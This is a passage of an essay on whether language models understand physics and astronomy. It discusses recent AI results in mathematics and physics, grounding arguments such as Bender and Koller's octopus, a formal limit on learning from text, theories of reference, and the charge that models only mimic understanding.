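By the end of 2026 there were many such results. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models proved in October that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is, roughly, that any method for solving certain logic puzzles needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Many published papers assume it, so a model that only followed the balance of the literature would have assumed it too.

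Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and many physicists expected that one type of interaction between them never occurred. In February 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* announced that it could occur under certain conditions. According to Anthropic (2026), the physicists chose the problem and worked out the cases with a few gluons by hand, but their formulas quickly became very long and they had not found a general one. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the formulas, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model found the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. A month later, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

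Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reports the newest results, both by Claude Fable 5.2. One problem was about the Hawking–Page transition, in which hot radiation in a certain kind of curved space gives way to a black hole. The other was about the modular bootstrap, a method that uses consistency requirements to narrow down the possible theories. Both are relevant to the search for a quantum theory of gravity.

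These results disprove Collins and Thorne's claim that models fail whenever a question is new and nobody has discussed it in print. Collins and Thorne do allow that computers can contribute to fields where everyone agrees on the rules and the remaining work is like solving set puzzles. Mathematics fits that description, since nobody needs to know an author's reputation to check a proof. But refuting an assumption that many published papers rely on is hardly routine work. The weaker claim that models do best where there is an agreed way to check the answer fits the evidence much better. It also fits the distinction Ting and colleagues draw between solving well-defined problems and finding good ones.

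Without such a check, the arguments go on as before. Antipov (2026) reports in *GPT-6 против Claude* that in late November 2026 a physicist at OpenAI derived a formula for the entropy of black holes, in work that used about 400 million tokens, and that a colleague disputed it.

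## Whether the comparison between astrophysicists and language models holds

Even when a language model answers a question about black holes correctly, people often say that it cannot understand the answer, because it has never experienced anything that the answer is about. But no astrophysicist has experienced a black hole either. In steps, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Astrophysicists understand black holes, at least in part.
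2. No astrophysicist has ever experienced a black hole.
3. Therefore, experience of a thing is not necessary for understanding it.
4. Therefore, a language model's lack of experience of black holes does not by itself show that it fails to understand them.

The argument removes one reason for denying that a language model understands black holes, but it gives no reason to say that the model does. A textbook has never experienced a black hole either, and nobody thinks that a textbook understands them. The argument also applies only to subjects that have no characteristic experience of their own, so it has no bearing on whether a model could know what red looks like.

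Some astronomers might reject the first premise. Rao (2026), in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, quotes a complaint that researchers have "given up on understanding accretion onto black holes", meaning how gas falls in, and now only classify the ways its X-rays flicker. If that complaint is right, astrophysicists understand the gas less well than the orbits further out. But the argument requires only that they understand some part of the subject, such as why heavier black holes are less dense.

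The words "by itself" in the last step matter more. People can skip any one meal without starving, but not every meal. Similarly, a person may be able to understand any one thing without experiencing it, but only because they have experienced many others.

### Rain, weight and a broken vase

In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". When someone says that it is raining, we assume that they have felt rain on their skin and perhaps regretted leaving an umbrella at home. Astrophysicists cannot experience a black hole, but they have felt gravity.

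A puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 suggests why this might be important. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), nobody can learn what words mean from a dictionary alone. The entry for "black hole" leads to "gravity", then to "mass", then to "weight" and back to "gravity". A reader who has carried a suitcase knows what weight is from experience, but a model trained only on text seems to have only more words to go on. Philosophers use the term "grounding" for the connection between words and things that such a model seems to lack.

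Studying human learners cannot settle whether understanding requires some experience, because they all have bodies. Models trained only on text are better evidence. In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott gives the sentence "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." People know that the vase broke, and Trott had expected this to require some experience of rocks and vases. But some text-only models interpret such sentences much as people do, though less reliably. Trott concludes that many abilities can develop at least partly without physical experience, although models may not exercise them the way people do.

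Trott also sees a problem with all such tests. Researchers can test a text-only model only with tasks and answers expressed in words. A model could in principle learn any such task from words, perhaps by a shortcut. The tests therefore can't detect anything that words leave out. Trott's examples include physical pain and the look of a particular face, which hardly anyone can describe well enough for a stranger to picture.

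This should worry someone who studies pain more than someone who studies black holes. Physicists write down what they know about black holes in equations so that strangers can use it. Some of what they know about building detectors is harder to write down, but that knowledge is about lasers and mirrors, not black holes. If a model lacks something it needs to understand the formula for the Schwarzschild radius, the lack should show when someone asks it to use the formula.

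### Streets that do not exist

Astrophysicists also have data that can prove them wrong. If S2's elliptical orbit had rotated in the opposite direction to the one general relativity predicts, the GRAVITY team would have seen it, whatever they believed about the theory. Someone who only reads about S2 depends on other people to notice such a discrepancy.

Keyon Vafa, who led the study of networks that predict orbits, has also shown what can go wrong without such checks. His team trained a network on directions for getting around Manhattan, and 99 per cent of its routes were accurate. But when the researchers drew the map that its answers implied, it included invented streets, some of which cut diagonally across the grid or jumped over Central Park. A taxi driver using that map would soon have discovered the errors, but the network only had to produce directions, and the invented streets seldom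 made those wrong.

One reply is that people, too, learn most of what they know about black holes by reading. Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, points out that even professionals are often "end users" of data. A military contractor built, launched and operated Gaia, the satellite that gave Gaia BH1 its name. Research astronomers took no part in this and receive tables of measurements that others have calibrated. Like the physicists at LIGO, they take much of their colleagues' work on trust.

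This reply only partly succeeds. A table of star positions can contradict a theory that everyone who compiled the table believes, whereas a textbook mostly passes on its author's conclusions. Astronomers who download Gaia's data have never touched the telescope, but they can still find that a star is not where they expected it to be.

A language model given the same table can get the same unexpected result. Hogg says that language models can now design, carry out and write up projects that analyse astronomical data. When a model fits an orbit to Gaia's measurements and the fit is bad, the measurements contradict its hypothesis much as they would contradict an astronomer's. Simulations help less because they show what a theory implies. They can expose a mistake in a derivation, but they cannot show that the theory itself is wrong.

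The objection therefore applies to models that only read, and there are fewer and fewer of these. A related difficulty is that a model may not keep what it has learnt. Hogg notes that a model asked later why it did an analysis in a certain way has to reconstruct the reason because it doesn't remember, but he accepts that long-term memory could change this.

### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that text cannot teach meaning. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders.

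The octopus manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a catapult she made for throwing coconuts, it can reply with praise. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as the link between words and what speakers use them to communicate.

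The story has proved a poor prediction about language models. The octopus had overheard only two people, but models have read a great deal about bears and can give sensible advice about them. Such advice does not refute Bender and Koller's other claim, that the islander herself supplies the meaning when she reads the praise for her catapult. On this view, readers could also be supplying the meaning of a model's advice about bears, or of its correct derivation of the Schwarzschild radius.

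### What a sentence leaves out

A theorem from August 2026 looks at first like a proof that the octopus must fail. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, consider a speaker who has a meaning M in mind, in some context C, and produces an utterance U. A listener who is present knows both U and C, while a reader has only U. The reader's average uncertainty about the meaning, H(M | U), is the sum of two parts:

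H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for the listener. The second is what the context reveals about the meaning beyond what the words do. If there are n possible meanings, the reader's chance p of picking the right one cannot exceed

1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1),

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose an astronomer looks at four stars on a screen and says "that one is too heavy", and she is equally likely to mean any of them. Her words leave log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which star she means. A colleague who sees where she is pointing knows which one it is, but someone who has only the transcript must guess, however many other transcripts they have read.

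Cheng and Cotterell checked the theorem on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, as in "have chewing gum?", and about a fifth of the lines did so. According to the theorem, the highest possible accuracy in identifying the pronoun is about 93 per cent. Copying the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guessing "I" scores 85 per cent, and none of six language models did much better. Three of the six were also trained on images, but this didn't help because they had no access to the television scene either.

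The theorem assumes that the speaker sends a single message, that the speaker and listener share the context, and that the reader knows none of it and cannot ask questions. Context includes anything said earlier, so a model that has the whole conversation, or a whole chapter, has some of the context that the theorem's reader lacks.

The limit also applies to people. An astrophysicist who had only the words "that one is too heavy" could not identify the star either, despite having felt weight and seen stars. The theorem therefore shows what any reader loses by not being there, but not whether a reader needs a body or can be a machine.

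Scientists write papers for people who were not there. Pointing at something would add little to a paper's statement that a white dwarf of 1.5 solar masses is too heavy to support itself, so a language model's absence from the writer's surroundings hardly matters for textbook physics. It matters more for the corridor conversations that Collins and Thorne think models miss, where much depends on who is speaking and what everyone already knows.

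A 2021 result by William Merrill and colleagues, which Cheng and Cotterell discuss, is closer to Bender and Koller's claim. Merrill's group proved that in some languages, no learner can work out from text alone which expressions mean the same thing, however much text it has. They did not show that the language of physics is one of these.

### Borrowed names

Another reply to the octopus argument draws on work by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s, which suggests that a speaker can talk about a thing after very little contact with it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this work to language models. In its example, a student called Luke knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except what he has read in one sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. If Luke repeats it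 to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His only real belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief cannot be what connects the name to Peano. The connection comes from other people, whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

By contrast, if ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be talking about anyone, because their tracks have no such history. Putnam argued that people also rely on living experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about beeches, because they use the word for whatever botanists would call a beech.

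Names in astronomy work the same way. If Sagittarius A* turns out to be a ball of dark matter, everyone who has called it a black hole will have said something false about it, including students who know it only from books. Language models learn the name from text written by people whose use of it goes back to the radio source Balick and Brown found. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer to things, even if the model has only received text. They don't claim to have proved this, because it depends on whether a model counts as a member of the community that uses the words.

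Kripke set a condition that models may not meet. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes him, a person who picks up a name must "intend when he learns it" to use it for the same thing. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" because they like the sound is no longer using the name to talk about the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that without this intention a borrowed word refers to something new or to nothing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making it too easy to join a linguistic community, and notes that Putnam expected speakers to intend to talk about the same kind of stuff as everyone else.

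Millière and Buckner describe several ways around Kripke's condition. Koch argues that developers build models to continue people's existing use of words, and that this fills the role Kripke gave to the intention. Pepp thinks people can pass on a name merely by repeating it, without the intention. Lederman and Mahowald treat models as a cultural technology whose sentences get their meaning from the human writing behind them. But they see a difficulty, because models can apparently invent names, for instance for part of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters, and an invented name has no earlier users to inherit a meaning from.

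Even if these replies succeed, they show little about whether a model understands. Luke can refer to Peano while understanding nothing about him, and Ada can refer to white dwarfs without being able to explain why the heavy ones collapse. Reference is too easy to distinguish people who understand a subject from those who don't.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that the meaning of a concept comes largely from its relations to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machines exist, and "black hole" was meaningful before anyone had found one, because physicists could say what one would be like. Understanding a subject also depends on grasping such relations, so a model that had learnt enough of them would have both meaning and understanding. Millière and Buckner object that a model might only imitate these relations by learning which words tend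 to occur together.

Researchers can investigate this by looking inside a network. One group trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that its internal numbers recorded which pieces were where. When they altered the record of a single square, the network's next move suited the altered board. The network had therefore built a record of a board it had never been shown, and used it to choose moves. Later studies suggest that the network relied on many local and sometimes conflicting rules, like the network with the incoherent map of Manhattan.

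A list of moves describes a game of Othello completely, so this result does not show that a model can represent a star. But Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that further training can produce internal states that are about the world if developers reward factually accurate answers, because those rewards favour states that track the facts. If they are right, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, since a model with a camera would still need training that rewarded it for getting things right.

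### What astronomers said in 2026

Astronomers have a more practical reason to ask these questions, because language models can now do some of their work. Ting and colleagues treat understanding as a skill people can have to different degrees. It consists in using knowledge and tools to achieve scientific aims. They compare language models to computer simulations. Twenty years ago some theorists thought that relying on simulations was not real theory, but astronomers now accept that simulations help them understand things like how galaxies evolve, for which knowing the equations is not enough.

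They also suggest that AI may be the first "other intelligence" people can have a meaningful conversation with, yet they end by calling understanding the universe "a distinctly human project". That doesn't follow from their own account. If understanding consists of practical skill and the ability to convey a picture to others, a machine could in principle have it. They object that present models struggle to judge which connections matter and what makes a scientific story worth telling, but they leave open whether this is only a technical limitation.

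Hogg thinks nobody can become an astrophysicist just by reading or taking classes. A person has to do something new and write it up so that others can criticise it. Hogg also claims that astrophysicists don't work mainly to find the answers. Anyone who only wanted to know the age of the universe could make a fortune in finance and pay a team of astronomers to measure it. If machines did nearly all the research, perhaps a billion times faster than one person could, people would be left to read the results, and Hogg expects they would eventually stop being astrophysicists.

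This argument is about what people would lose. Hogg accepts that research by machines would produce new knowledge and that language models can already generate "novel, interesting, and correct content", but maintains that they "show no signs of intelligence". If an astrophysicist has to do research as well as read about it, the same standard would rule out a model that only reads, but not obviously one that carries out its own projects.

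Rao starts from the assumption that AI "can write papers but cannot do astrophysics", and acknowledges that the reasons for it lack rigorous proof. In a more formal version of the assumption, every paper has a quality q. AI can write papers up to a quality q_c, which may rise over time, but only people can write papers above a higher level, q_h. Rao uses this to argue that machines will take over routine papers and free astronomers for deeper work. But Rao doesn't say how to recognise a paper above q_h. Without a test, people can conclude that any paper by a machine is below q_h, however good it is.

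Peiris (2026), in *Large language models are not the problem*, takes a similar risk. If a statistical process with "no understanding of the underlying physics" can replicate a scientist's contribution, Peiris writes, then the work was not scientific enough to begin with. Someone could use this rule to dismiss anything a language model achieves. But Peiris also describes thin work without referring to machines, with examples such as running an existing program on new data, or adding a few parameters to a model and refitting it. Anyone can check whether a paper by a language model fits that description, and a proof of a new theorem, for example, does not.

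### The charge of mimicry

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, says he thinks many critics of AI have made their position impossible to refute. He says they accept that a machine performed well but dismiss the performance as imitation, as they would any other. He finds the same pattern in older disputes about animals. When crows bent wire into hooks, sceptics called it instinct, and after further experiments they called it conditioning. Bumblebees that had watched another bee roll a ball to a target later rolled a nearer ball instead of the one they had seen move, but people still said bumblebees acted by reflex.

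Gilestro's most uncomfortable example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman whose poems so surprised people in Boston that in 1772 eighteen prominent citizens questioned her to find out whether she had written them. They confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, though according to Gilestro he identified no technical fault in the poems. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, not the wrong done to her.

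Gilestro does not object to things that nobody can observe, so a critic cannot answer the argument just by saying that understanding is hard to observe. Scientists accept dark matter because it bends light and changes how galaxies move. If "real understanding" makes no difference to what a system does or to what goes on inside it, no evidence could show who has it. People who disagree about what Sagittarius A* is have some evidence to argue about, the shadow in the radio image. Someone who says that a model only mimics understanding needs comparable evidence.

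Gilestro therefore asks critics to say what would change their minds. They must describe a test that someone could run, commit to it before seeing the results, and give a person who passes the same credit as a model. Rao's q_h fails because it comes with no test. Chen's view faces a weaker objection, since Gilestro considers it reasonable to hold that meaning requires a body, as long as no one uses this to deny what a model can do.

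Hills's list gives critics a good way to answer. A critic could write a set of claims about black holes, some sound and some physically impossible, like the merger that LIGO should not have seen. The critic would ask specialists and models to build on each claim, without warning them that some were false, and count how often they objected. If a model did as well as the specialists on claims written after its training, the critic would concede that it checks what people tell it. Questions about changed cases could test whether it can use an explanation. Ben would fail those questions too, so the standard is the same for people.

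Critics may sometimes have to change a test after a model passes it. For example, the models that defined a rhyme scheme but failed to follow it gave examiners a good reason to rely less on definitions. Such a change is fair if the new test measures something people already considered part of understanding, and if the critic again says beforehand what result would count.

Gilestro's conditions are just as useful against people who are sure that models do understand. Someone who blames every failure on a badly worded prompt or an outdated model has not said what would change their mind either, though these explanations are often reasonable.
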